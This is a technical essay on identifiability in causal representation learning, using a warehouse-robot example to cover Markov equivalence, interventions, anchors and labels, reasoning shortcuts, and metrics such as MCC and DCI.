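A researcher can be unsure about a causal graph in two ways. If she knows what the variables are but not which way some of the arrows point, she knows the graph up to Markov equivalence. If she knows every arrow but not what the nodes stand for, as in 2 → 3 → 1, she knows the graph up to isomorphism, meaning up to a relabelling of the nodes that preserves every arrow. Beckers (2020) points out in *Equivalent Causal Models* that Markov equivalence does not apply to models built from different variables. Two laboratories that have each recovered three latents may not know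 whether their variables are the same, and therefore whether Markov equivalence applies.

### Unknown arrows

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls two graphs Markov equivalent if any positive distribution that factorizes according to one also factorizes according to the other. The chain B → D → A corresponds to the factorization

p(B) p(D | B) p(A | D).

Since p(B) p(D | B) = p(D) p(B | D), the same density equals p(D) p(B | D) p(A | D), which is the factorization for the fork B ← D → A. Reversing the other arrow in the same way gives p(A) p(D | A) p(B | D), the factorization for B ← D ← A. Without interventions or further assumptions, no amount of data on charge, deliveries and approval can distinguish these three graphs. The graphs differ under intervention, however. If a manager orders extra deliveries, only approval changes in the first graph, both approval and charge change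 in the second, and only charge changes in the third.

In the graph B → A ← D, by contrast, charge and deliveries are independent but become dependent once we know the approval. Suppose the supervisor approves exactly when the robot is fully charged or has met its quota. If she approves of a robot with a flat battery, it must have met its quota. A node like A, with arrows from two variables that have no link between them, is called an unshielded collider. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) proves that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013) states the same criterion. No other graph is equivalent to B → A ← D, because reversing either arrow removes the collider. Adding an arrow from B to D would shield the collider, and the graph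 would then be one of the six graphs that link every pair, all of which are equivalent.

### Why hidden variables make matters worse

If someone has measured charge and deliveries, a correlation between them at least rules out the graph with no arrows. With latent variables she loses even this. Take the equations B = ν₁, D = 2B + ν₂ and A = 3D + ν₃, where the disturbances ν are independent. Substituting gives

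B = ν₁, D = 2ν₁ + ν₂, A = 6ν₁ + 3ν₂ + ν₃.

Another model can use the three disturbances as its latents. Its mixing function first computes B, D and A from them and then applies f, so the model produces the same images, but its graph has no arrows. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* how the mixing function can absorb a single arrow in this way, and call the resulting ambiguity transitivity.

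Interventions help only if they reach the right variables. When two measured variables have no hidden common cause, intervening on either one settles the direction of the arrow between them. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, show that this fails for latents. In their example, Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, and the analyst sees two mixtures,

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

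An intervention then cuts the variance of Z₂ from 1 to 1/4. A rival model has independent latents, ε₁ and Z₂, with X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3Z₂. Both models give X₁ and X₂ variances of 20 and 13 before the intervention and 8 and 6.25 after it, and a covariance of −16 before and −7 after. So even with data from an intervention on the cause, Z₂, the analyst can't tell whether it affects the other latent. Squires and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, some cases can't be resolved with fewer interventions than latents.

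### An equivalence class for latents and graphs together

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, ask how much interventions can reveal when both the causal equations and the mixing function may be nonlinear and of any form. A solution is a pair (h, G), where the encoder h turns images into latents and G is a graph over those latents. Two solutions are equivalent if

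h₂ = P ∘ φ ∘ h₁ and G₂ = π(G₁).

Here φ applies a smooth invertible function to each latent separately, π relabels the nodes, and P reorders the coordinates to match. For example, if the true graph is B → D → A, one equivalent solution has the coordinates (D³, −A, B) and the graph 3 → 1 → 2. The same coordinates with the graph 1 → 2 → 3 would not be equivalent, because the node labels have to match the order of the coordinates.

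No smaller class is possible without more direct supervision. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, for every intervention on the true latents, an intervention on the same number of equivalent latents produces the same images. If a manager makes the robot deliver two or three parcels with equal probability, an analyst who uses D³ will say that the manager set the analyst's variable to 8 or 27 with equal probability. Since every experiment on the true latents can be redescribed this way, more experiments of the same type can't show that the analyst's scale or numbering differs from the true one.

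They then give two theorems under which the data determine this class. Both assume that the analyst knows the number of latents, that the mixing function is smooth and invertible, and that every combination of latent values is possible. Both also assume faithfulness, which means that the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies. The equations D = 2B + ν₂ and A = 3D − 6B + ν₃ violate faithfulness, because the two effects of B on A cancel and leave A = 3ν₂ + ν₃.

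| Requirement | Two latents | Any number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Data without interventions | A data set that the analyst knows to be free of them | Not needed |
| Interventions | One perfect intervention on each latent | Two different perfect interventions on each latent |
| Knowledge of the targets | None | Which data sets form a pair with the same target |
| Size of the change | The ratio of the target's new density to its old one always rises, or always falls, with the target | The same for the ratio of the two new densities |
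| Fine-tuning | A further condition excludes it | No further condition |

The second theorem therefore requires six data sets for B, D and A. The analyst might know that two of them come from the same experimental setup with different settings, but not what the setup changes.

### Dividing one density by another

The proof of the second theorem resembles the subtraction that Khemakhem and colleagues use for independent latents. Suppose a manager draws the number of deliveries from one distribution, p₁, in the first data set and from another, p₂, in the second, ignoring the charge both times. The latents' joint densities are

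p(B) p₁(D) p(A | D) and p(B) p₂(D) p(A | D).

If we divide the density of an image in the first data set by its density in the second, the factors for B and A cancel, and so does the unknown stretching by the mixing function. The same happens in any rival model that fits both data sets. If the rival model attributes the two interventions to its coordinate ẑₖ, with new densities q₁ and q₂, then

p₁(D) / p₂(D) = q₁(ẑₖ) / q₂(ẑₖ).

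The left side always rises or always falls with D, so we can solve for D and see that it depends only on the coordinate ẑₖ. For example, if we treat D as continuous and p₁ and p₂ are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 2 and 0, the logarithm of the left side is 2D − 2. Repeating the argument for B and A separates all three latents.

If the manager had changed only how strongly deliveries depend on charge, the ratio would be p₁(D | B) / p₂(D | B). This ratio generally varies with both D and B, so the argument would no longer isolate D.

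Perfect interventions also reveal the direction of the arrows, which is how they distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. Once the manager sets deliveries (D) without regard to anything else, whatever still depends on D must be an effect of D. In the chain B → D → A, approval (A) still depends on deliveries but charge (B) doesn't. Component-wise changes preserve these dependences, so any alternative graph must reproduce them.

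With only two latents, D → A, and one intervention on each, the ordinary data can serve as the second member of the pair for D, because D has no causes. They can't for A, because its ordinary density depends on D. The proof instead uses the independence of A from D under a perfect intervention. The map from the rival's approval coordinate to A must then carry the same input distribution to the same output distribution at every value of D. Only one increasing and one decreasing map can do that, and a smooth map can't jump between them as D changes, so the map doesn't depend on D.

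A rival model might also swap the targets, attributing the intervention on deliveries to its second latent and the one on approval to its first. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out with the condition on fine-tuning. Take the ratio of approval's new density to its old one, both given deliveries. The condition requires that the average of some continuous function of this ratio change when someone intervenes on deliveries. They argue that this should hold unless the old and new mechanisms happen to match in a special way. They conjecture that one intervention per latent is enough for larger graphs too, but with n latents there are n! − 1 ways to mismatch the targets, which is five for three latents.

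### Testing right and wrong graphs

To test the first theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated data from 50 random processes with two latents, V₁ → V₂. The second latent was a multiple of the first plus Gaussian noise, and a small neural network mixed both into two observed variables. For each process, they generated 200,000 points without intervention and another 200,000 under a perfect intervention on each latent. They fitted four versions of a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that assigns a probability density to data. One version used the correct graph and intervention targets, and the other three used the wrong graph, the wrong targets or both.

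In most of the 50 cases, the correct version fitted held-out data best. Its latents also had an average correlation close to 1 with the true ones, while the other three versions did not recover them. This supports choosing between graphs by how well they fit, at least when the rest of the model is right. Here the fitted models had the correct number of latents and the correct linear Gaussian form, so only the graph and targets could be wrong.

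A second experiment used a nonlinear fork, V₂ ← V₁ → V₃, with 20 random processes and only one intervention per latent, fewer than the theorem requires. The best-fitting model usually had the right targets or was an equivalent one that swapped the two effects, but the margin was less clear than in the first experiment. The researchers supplied the causal order and did not extract the arrows from the fitted network. They acknowledge that searching over graphs and targets becomes intractable even with a moderate number of latents.

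### Imperfect interventions, paired images and changing conditions

Squires and colleagues recover the full graph for linear models from ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each latent. With imperfect (soft) interventions, they guarantee only the transitive closure, which is the graph with an arrow from every variable to everything it affects, directly or indirectly. The closure of B → D → A includes B → A, so the analyst can't tell whether the supervisor also reacts to the charge lamp.

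Suppose she does, and A = 3D + 4B + ν₃. An imperfect intervention changes this to A = 2D + 2B + ν₃. A rival analyst uses D̂ = D + 2B and Â = A + 2B. The two equations become

Â = 3D̂ + ν₃ and Â = 2D̂ + ν₃,

and the direct arrow from B has disappeared from both. The rival's graph is the plain chain, and it fits all the data. A second imperfect intervention could expose it. If the new equation were A = D + 3B + ν₃, the rival would get Â = D̂ + 3B + ν₃ and would need the arrow again.

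*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) finds that, with linear mixing, one imperfect intervention per latent is enough to recover the exact graph if the causal equations are mildly nonlinear. Without that assumption, it guarantees only the closure, and each recovered latent may be mixed with its ancestors. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) also needs an additional assumption to recover the graph itself rather than only its closure.

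Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, use the before-and-after pairs described earlier, in which each latent is sometimes the only target of a perfect intervention. They prove that two models give the same distribution of pairs if and only if the models are isomorphic, so the pairs determine the graph as well as the latents. The isomorphism also covers the equations, because applying one model's equation and then rescaling the result must give the same answer as rescaling the inputs and then applying the other model's equation. The arrows can be inferred from the new values, since A changes with the new value of D only if D is one of its ancestors. Such pairs are hard to collect because everything the intervention doesn't affect, such as the supervisor's mood that day, must be the same in both images. The 2023 theorems need only separate collections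 of images.

An analyst can also recover the latents without fully determining the graph between them. Liu and colleagues study linear Gaussian models whose weights vary with an observed condition, such as the work shift. If each weight would be zero under some reference condition, and the conditions vary enough, the latents are identifiable up to order, scale and an additive constant. Their independences then determine the graph only up to Markov equivalence.

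Liu and colleagues determine the direction of the remaining arrows by assuming that each variable's mechanism changes independently of the others. For example, suppose D = B + ν, where ν has variance 1, and the variance of B rises from 1 to 3 in another shift while the equation for D stays the same. An analyst who reversed the arrow would have to say that the variance of D rose from 2 to 4 and that the best prediction of B from D happened to change from D/2 to 3D/4 at the same time.

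### What an equivalent graph can tell a manager

Suppose the analyst has recovered the latents and the graph up to the 2023 equivalence. She can't tell a manager what would happen to approval if the robot delivered six parcels, because she doesn't know which value of her coordinate means six. But she can say what would happen if the second variable took the value it has in a particular photograph. Every equivalent model predicts the same distribution of images under that intervention, as long as the analysts using those models agree on which of their nodes correspond.

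She can also report how strong each arrow is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a measure of causal influence that compares the true distribution P with one in which someone has cut the arrow. To cut D → A, replace the deliveries that feed into approval with an independent draw from the distribution of D, and leave everything else alone. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

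influence(D → A) = KL(P ‖ P with the arrow D → A cut).

In the chain, D is the only cause of A, so cutting the arrow replaces p(A | D) with p(A). The influence is then the mutual information of D and A, which component-wise changes do not alter. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that the influence of every arrow is the same in all equivalent models.

This lets the analyst detect a change in the warehouse without naming anything. If D and A are jointly Gaussian and their correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.9, she sees the influence of one node on another rise from about 0.32 bits to 1.2. However, the measure has no sign, so it is the same whether deliveries please the supervisor or annoy her. It also depends on how much the cause varies. If A = D + ν₃ and both D and ν₃ have variance 1, the influence is 0.5 bits. If the variance of D rises to 15, the influence becomes 2 bits, although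 the supervisor reacts to each delivery as before.

### Naming a node by its position

Whether a node's position in the graph identifies it depends on the graph's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its arrows unchanged. In the chain 2 → 3 → 1, only node 2 has no cause, only node 1 has no effect, and only node 3 has both a cause and an effect. Someone who knows that the true graph is B → D → A can therefore match 2 to B, 3 to D and 1 to A.

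| True graph | Symmetries, including no change | What position can identify |
|---|---|---|
| B → D → A | 1 | All three variables |
| B → D → A and B → A | 1 | All three variables |
| B → D, with A separate | 1 | All three variables |
| B → A ← D | 2 | Approval, but not which cause is charge |
| B ← D → A | 2 | Deliveries, but not which effect is charge |
| No arrows | 6 | None |

In the graph B → A ← D, one cause could be named "charge" and the other "deliveries", and swapping the names would leave the graph unchanged. An analyst might use the strengths of the arrows to decide which name belongs to which cause, but only if the analyst already knows which cause matters more to the supervisor.

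If the analyst knows the chain only up to both isomorphism and Markov equivalence, she has three unnamed nodes in a row with no arrows. She can identify the middle one as deliveries, but swapping the two ends leaves the row unchanged, so she can't tell charge from approval.

Liu and colleagues fix an order for four unnamed variables before training, which spares the algorithm from having to rule out loops. In their example, the true causal order is size → color → shape → location, and they explain that the first variable must therefore take on the meaning of size. But a reader can identify the first variable as size only if they already know the true order, because the same row of four nodes would fit any other chain of four variables.

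For the robot, nodes are therefore named by matching their positions in the graph to a description in words. An analyst who believes that charge drives deliveries and deliveries drive approval will call the first node "charge". A colleague might believe that an approving supervisor assigns more deliveries, and that deliveries end at a charging station, so she would call the same node "approval". Both beliefs describe a chain, so the two analysts can't tell who is right from the images and interventions alone, because the interventions are described only by node number. To find out, someone has to look at what the node changes in an image.

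Liu and colleagues' own image experiment shows how easy that can be. A diamond's colour affects a triangle's, which affects a square's. Changing the first learned variable affected the other two, changing the second affected only the third, and changing the third affected neither of the others, which matches the true chain. But the researchers could call the first variable "the diamond" because the shapes stay in fixed places and anyone can see which one changes colour.

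### Means, ends and by-products

An analyst can name the variables correctly and still not know what a robot is pursuing if she doesn't know the direction of a causal arrow between them. Suppose she has identified deliveries and approval, and she sees that the robot's choices raise both. She knows that one affects the other, but not which is the cause.

| What the robot wants | If deliveries cause approval | If approval causes deliveries |
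|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | Approval is a by-product | Approval is a means |
| Approval only | Deliveries are a means | Deliveries are a by-product |

Both variables count as goal variables in all four cells, because the robot's choices tend to raise them. Finding the direction of the causal arrow between them would narrow the four cells to one column. For example, if deliveries cause approval, the robot can't be seeking approval in order to get more deliveries.

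To select a row, the analyst has to break the link between the variables and see how the robot responds. If deliveries cause approval, the supervisor could announce that she will show the same approval whether or not the robot delivers. A robot that understands this and wants only approval then has no reason to deliver, while one that wants deliveries still does. A robot that delivers out of habit might keep delivering whichever it wants.

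The transitive closure can be enough to rule out some means. Charge can be a means to approval only if it affects approval, directly or through deliveries. The closure records whether it does, but not by which route. If the supervisor reacts to the charge lamp itself, a robot that wants approval could get some by charging, without delivering anything.

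## Resolving the remaining ambiguity with labels, anchors and paired data

An analyst can call a node "charge" or "approval" only after someone has looked at the images. That person's report is an anchor, outside information that rules out some of the remaining transformations. How much of this information the analyst needs depends on how many transformations remain.

Suppose a theorem recovers ten latents up to order and sign. There are 10! = 3,628,800 orders and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, or about 3.7 billion possibilities. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so picking out the right one takes at least 32 answers (2³¹ is about 2.1 billion and 2³² about 4.3 billion). Someone who compares two images on all ten latents gives ten answers, so only four pairs of images might be enough.

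A finite number of yes-or-no answers can't single out an unknown matrix or continuous function, because there are infinitely many candidates. Exact numerical labels can determine a matrix, just as four parcel counts were enough to find deliveries among three mixed coordinates. For ten latents, eleven images with exact labels for every latent are usually enough. But labels alone can't determine an unknown increasing function. If a coordinate is 10 for two parcels and 30 for five, a value of 20 could correspond to any number between two and five. More labels narrow that range, but the analyst has to assume that the function is smooth to estimate the values between labels.

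### What each anchor removes

Wei (2026), in *Anchor–Stabilizer Theory for Identifiable Representation Learning*, defines what an anchor leaves undetermined as the set of transformations that preserve both the distribution of the data and the anchored information. With two anchors, only the transformations that preserve the information in both remain, so two anchors can be enough together when neither is enough alone. Xi and Bloem-Reddy derive the same rule for known environments, such as work shifts. In their theorem, the remaining ambiguity is the intersection of one set of transformations per environment, so adding an environment can shrink the ambiguity but never increase it.

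The table assumes that the analyst has already recovered B, D and A up to order and continuous component-wise functions, and that there is no noise.

| Anchor | Example | What it rules out | What remains unknown about D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known intervention target | A note that the manager changed deliveries in one data set | Any other coordinate for D | An increasing or decreasing function |
| Pair that shares a factor | Two images that have only their number of parcels in common | Any other coordinate for D | An increasing or decreasing function |
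| Rankings | Pairs of images ranked by number of parcels | Other coordinates and the wrong direction | An increasing function |
| Labels for one latent | Parcel counts for twenty images | Other coordinates, the wrong direction and wrong values at the labelled points | The function between those points |
| Reference point with a unit | For a known coordinate, one image with no parcels and one with a single parcel | The wrong direction, zero point and unit | Nothing if the function is linear, otherwise its shape |

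A ranking can usually identify D among ten independent latents within ten comparisons. There are twenty candidates for D, since each coordinate could run forwards or backwards. The first comparison rules out D's own coordinate run backwards. Every comparison also has an even chance of ruling out each of the 18 candidates that involve other coordinates. After ten comparisons, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 18/1,024, or about 0.02.

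A reference point with a unit can mislead. If the coordinate is 2D + 5, its values for the two images in the last row are 5 and 7, and the analyst can convert any other value into a number of parcels. If the coordinate is D³, the values are 0 and 1, so she will conclude that it equals the number of parcels and will report eight parcels when there are two. One more labelled image, with several parcels, would reveal the mistake.

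Pairs and interventions can also help separate the latents in the first place. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) show that 30 earlier theorems all rely on some property of a group of latents staying the same across the data, and on the encoder preserving that property. In a pair of images, the property can be the exact values of the shared latents. In collections from before and after an intervention on approval, it is the distribution of charge and deliveries. If the other latents change enough, the encoder isolates the unchanged group, though it may mix the latents inside it, as in the theorem about content and style. The property need not stay the same for a causal reason. In a simulation, Yao and colleagues found that methods designed for interventions needed only an unchanged distribution, whether or not a real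 intervention had produced it. Recovering the causal graph usually does require causal assumptions.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, ask what labels, pairs and rankings guarantee when no theorem has separated the latents beforehand. They split disentanglement into two properties. For a coordinate ẑ₁ that is meant to represent deliveries, these are:

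- Consistency: as long as ẑ₁ stays fixed, the number of parcels in the decoded image stays the same, whatever happens to the other coordinates.
- Restrictiveness: when only ẑ₁ changes, nothing in the decoded image changes except the number of parcels.

To state consistency exactly, draw ẑ₁ once, then draw the remaining coordinates twice, independently, from their distribution given ẑ₁. Call the two draws r and r′. If g is the decoder and D(x) is the true number of parcels in an image x, consistency means that

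E[(D(g(ẑ₁, r)) − D(g(ẑ₁, r′)))²] = 0.

For restrictiveness, draw r once and ẑ₁ twice, and require the same of every latent other than D.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose the only variables are deliveries (D) and approval (A), and the analyst recovers (D, A − D). Her first coordinate is consistent because it determines the number of parcels. It is not restrictive, because raising it by one while holding the second coordinate fixed also raises approval by one. If she recovers (D − A, A) instead, the first coordinate is restrictive, because raising it by one while holding the second fixed adds a parcel and changes nothing else. But it is not consistent, since the same value of D − A is compatible with any number of parcels. An analyst needs consistency to read deliveries from a coordinate and restrictiveness to change deliveries without side effects.

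Shu and colleagues prove that labels for a factor, pairs that share it, and rankings by it each guarantee consistency, provided the model reproduces the distribution of the supervised data exactly. For pairs, the model generates two images with the same ẑ₁ but different values for the other latent variables, and these pairs must be distributed like the real ones. The real pairs always have equal numbers of parcels, so the generated pairs do too.

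None of these anchors guarantees restrictiveness, even if every image has an exact label. The paper's counterexample has an angle and a point in a disc, which we can picture as the direction a robot faces and its position on a round floor. Every direction and every position is equally likely. A rival model represents the direction correctly but rotates the position by that same angle. The disc looks the same after any rotation, so the rival fits all the images and all the labels for direction. But if the robot is one metre east of the centre, changing the rival's direction coordinate by 90 degrees both turns the robot and moves it to a point one metre north of the centre.

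To get restrictiveness for deliveries (D), the analyst needs pairs in which only deliveries change. A coordinate is restricted to D exactly when the other coordinates are consistent with B and A, so pairs that share B and A provide the guarantee. Under a technical condition on which latent values are possible, combining pairs that share {B, D} with pairs that share {D, A} guarantees consistency for D alone. Consistency for every latent guarantees full disentanglement, as does restrictiveness for every latent.

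In practice, consistency and restrictiveness often occur together. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on images of coloured shapes, each with supervision aimed at only one of these properties for one or more factors, but the scores for the two properties were still strongly correlated. They attribute the correlation to the models' inductive biases, since the supervision doesn't guarantee it, and suspect that it has led researchers to believe that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it. They also found exceptions among previously published models. In one, changing a coordinate changed only an object's colour, but the colour that a given value produced depended on the other coordinates.

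### How many labels are enough

The theorems of Shu and colleagues assume unlimited data. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) ran an early large experiment on small numbers of labels in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, training over 52,000 models on four sets of simple images. They labelled either 100 or 1,000 images from each set, and 100 labels covered between 0.01 and 0.5 percent of a set.

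They used the labels in two ways. For 23,040 models they trained without labels and then used the labels to choose the best models. For another 28,800 they also included the labels in the training. They repeated both with imperfect labels, and counted how often training on the labels gave the better result:

| Type of label (100 labelled images) | Training on the labels did better |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% of trials |
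| Rounded to at most five values | 64.8% |
| Random in 10% of cases | 67.5% |
| Only two of the factors labelled | 50.0% |

Both approaches tolerated rounded and noisy labels well. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer precisely. Their advice makes sense for telling factors apart, which is mostly what their scores measure, but labels with only five values give little information about a coordinate's scale. Models trained on the labels alone did worse than those that also learned from unlabelled images.

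Their experiment does not say how many labels a new problem needs. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, derive such a number for latents that another method has already recovered up to order and component-wise functions. For each concept, their algorithm predicts the labels from all the coordinates at once, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful coordinates to zero. It then matches concepts to coordinates so that the total weight is as large as possible and no two concepts share a coordinate. To estimate the weights with an error of at most E, it is enough to have

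n ≥ 64c²σ²[p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)] / E²

labelled examples. Here d is the number of latents, p is the number of features that describe each coordinate's curve, σ is the noise in the labels, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and c depends on how correlated the coordinates are. The number of latents appears only inside a logarithm. With p = 4 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 latents to 1,000 requires only 1.7 times as many labels.

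The guarantee requires the coordinates to be nearly uncorrelated. Even in the simplest case, with one feature per coordinate, no two coordinates may have a correlation above about 0.07. Deliveries and approval would almost certainly be more correlated than that. In simulations the algorithm still worked with much higher correlations, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested several versions of the algorithm on rendered images of objects whose position, rotation and lighting change over time. For a version that fits flexible curves, the results were:

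| Labelled examples | Concepts matched to the wrong coordinates | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | Less than none (worse than guessing the average) |
| 20 | 35% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 55% |

Matching coordinates to concepts is a choice from a finite list, and a hundred labels were nearly enough to make it. Learning the function from each coordinate to its concept took more labels, and even 10,000 left part of each concept's variance unexplained.

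### Uniqueness by convention

An analyst can also remove all the ambiguity without labels. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a model becomes strongly identifiable if the analyst fixes the latents' distribution in enough environments before training the rest of the model. This result requires no restriction on the mixing function beyond the basic assumptions.

Suppose that there is one latent, and that she fixes its distribution as a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 0 on the day shift, and mean 1 on the night shift. Any remaining transformation T must preserve both distributions, so it must also preserve the ratio of their densities. At z this ratio is

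p_night(z) / p_day(z) = exp(z − 1/2).

The ratio is different for every z, so T(z) = z and no ambiguity remains. Every laboratory that adopts these two distributions and fits the images perfectly will assign the same number to the same image.

But another laboratory could have given the day shift a mean of 1 and the night shift a mean of 0. Its model would also be strongly identifiable and fit the same images, but its latent would be 1 − z, so if the first laboratory's coordinate rises with deliveries, the second's falls. The images can't show which direction is right, because each laboratory chose its direction when it fixed the distributions. Fixing them makes the latent unique within each model but doesn't establish what it represents.

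The convention is still useful because laboratories that share it can compare readings, and every task based on the latents becomes identifiable. Xi and Bloem-Reddy recommend publishing the fixed distributions with any results, and acknowledge that fixing them leaves questions of interpretation open. A poor choice of distributions can also prevent the model from fitting the data. To avoid this, researchers can first learn the distributions and then freeze them during training.

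### Labels that fit the wrong variable

Labels add information about meaning, but a model can fit them using a feature that only correlates with the intended one. For example, Fokkema and colleagues note that a concept model trained on photographs from Switzerland might learn to associate "cow" with mountains. In the warehouse, suppose an analyst labels 100 images as "busy" or "quiet", and the supervisor approves in the busy ones and disapproves in the quiet ones, with five exceptions. She can use only those five images to determine whether a coordinate tracks deliveries or approval. To get twenty such images, she can label about 400 at random or search for twenty in which deliveries and approval don't match.

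Concept leakage can occur even when every label is right. For example, a network might output 0.9 for "approved" when the battery is full and 0.7 when it is low. Both round to "yes", but a later part of the network can infer the battery level from the difference. Fokkema and colleagues prevent this by predicting each concept from a single recovered coordinate or block. This works only if the earlier method separated the latents.

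In one of their experiments, it apparently did not. On simulated data with ten latents, a linear version of their algorithm used 10,000 labels to match the coordinates of two different encoders to the right concepts. With one encoder, the matched coordinates explained 77 percent of the concepts' variance. With the other, they explained only 28 percent, and replacing the linear function with a neural network raised this only to 31 percent. An analyst who checked only the matching would have found no errors in either case, although the second encoder's coordinates lacked most of the information she wanted.

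### Reasoning shortcuts

Labels that give only a task's final answer are weaker still. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reviews systems in which a network extracts concepts from an image and a fixed rule turns them into an answer. Such a system can take a reasoning shortcut, getting the right answers from the wrong concepts, as the bonus network did.

In the overview's smallest example, a network learns to read handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If it gives every image of the same digit the same value from 0 to 9, there are ten ways to choose values for the 4 and the 5 that add up to 9, and six ways to choose values for the 3 and the 2 that add up to 5. All 60 combinations get both sums right, but 59 of them misread some of the digits. For example, one reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4.

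More varied sums or labels on the digits can remove the wrong solutions. Adding the sum 2 + 4 = 6 leaves six solutions, and adding 2 + 2 = 4 leaves only the right one. Labelling the 4 also settles the 5 and leaves six solutions, and labelling the 2 settles the rest. These counts are a best case, because a flexible network might classify a labelled 4 correctly but misclassify digits in another person's handwriting.

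More examples of the same task don't always resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a self-driving car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two will stop correctly in every combination of pedestrians and lights, so more data from this task can't reveal the mistake. Adding a second task can reveal it. If the car may pass a red light in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians, a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light will drive on in an emergency. Finding this error with concept labels would be safer than finding it on the road, but labelling is expensive. The overview describes finding effective remedies that need little labelling as an open problem.

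Checking the concepts on a sample of images is also not enough. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a translation between a model's variables and a person's words can hold for every training example and fail on a new one. Checking every possible input is infeasible, since even 100 black-or-white pixels have about 10³⁰ configurations. But if three yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the task, there are only eight combinations to check.

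Labels also pass on the labeller's idea of a concept. A manager who uses "approval" to mean that the supervisor will sign off on the work should base the labels on the supervisor's decisions, not her facial expressions.

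## Measuring recovery up to an equivalence class

An identifiability theorem describes what a perfectly trained model recovers from unlimited data. To find out what a real model recovers, researchers usually generate data from latents they chose themselves, train the model without showing it those latents, and compare its coordinates with the true values. The score they use to summarize the comparison ignores some differences and penalizes others, so it tests recovery up to a particular equivalence class. *Who Guards the Guardians?* reviews 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R² and two on a score called DCI.

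### How to compute the common scores

The MCC compares latents and coordinates one pair at a time. Khemakhem and colleagues, who used it to test their method on simulated data, describe it as a standard measure in ICA. It takes three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every true latent and every recovered coordinate, and drop the signs.
2. Match each latent with a different coordinate so that the matched correlations have the largest possible sum.
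3. Average the matched correlations.

For d latents, this gives

MCC = (1/d) × max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|.

The matching undoes any reordering, and taking absolute values of the correlations undoes any sign change, so a recovered coordinate equal to −A gets a perfect score. The usual Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, so MCC with Pearson correlations tests recovery up to order, sign and scale. If D is a standard Gaussian and the analyst recovers D³, their Pearson correlation is 3/√15, or about 0.77. The Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values and is 1 in absolute value for every increasing or decreasing function, so MCC with Spearman correlations tests recovery up to order and a continuous, invertible function of each coordinate.

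*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the name MCC for a different calculation. It trains a small neural network to predict each latent from each coordinate, then averages the best result for each latent, even if the same coordinate is best for several. Suppose D and A are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.95, and a model recovers D in one coordinate and noise in the other. The usual MCC is about 0.5, because it has to match one latent with the noise coordinate. The other version gives about 0.95, because the coordinate that recovers D also predicts 90 percent of the variance in A.

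R² comes from a probe that predicts each true latent from all the coordinates at once:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the latent).

Researchers usually train the probe on some of the data, compute R² on the rest and average it over the latents. A linear probe can undo any invertible affine change, so its R² tests recovery only up to such a change and can't show that any latent has its own coordinate. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) therefore reports MCC where its theory separates individual latents and R² where the theory recovers only a subspace.

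A nonlinear probe suits latents recovered in groups, but the meaning of its score depends on which coordinates the probe can use. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark built from simulated scenes, measures how much of the variance in a true group the matching recovered group explains. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) predicts each group from the whole representation. With the whole representation as input, a perfect score shows that the information about a group is present, but not that it is separate from everything else.

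DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. All three parts start from a probe that predicts the latents and reports how important each coordinate was for each prediction. To compute the disentanglement part, DCI-D, let pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinate i's total importance that goes to latent j. The coordinate's score is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d,

where H is the entropy of the shares. Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one latent and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. DCI-D averages these scores, with more weight on the more important coordinates. If the probe is nonlinear, DCI-D tests whether each coordinate is a function of a single latent, and it allows several coordinates to share one. It is also a strict score. With two latents, a coordinate whose importance is split 90 to 10 gets only 0.53.

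Completeness applies the same calculation to each latent, to see whether the importance for predicting it is concentrated in one coordinate. Informativeness measures prediction accuracy. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connects these scores to linear and nonlinear identifiability and adds a measure of how powerful a probe must be to use the representation.

### One rotation, three scores

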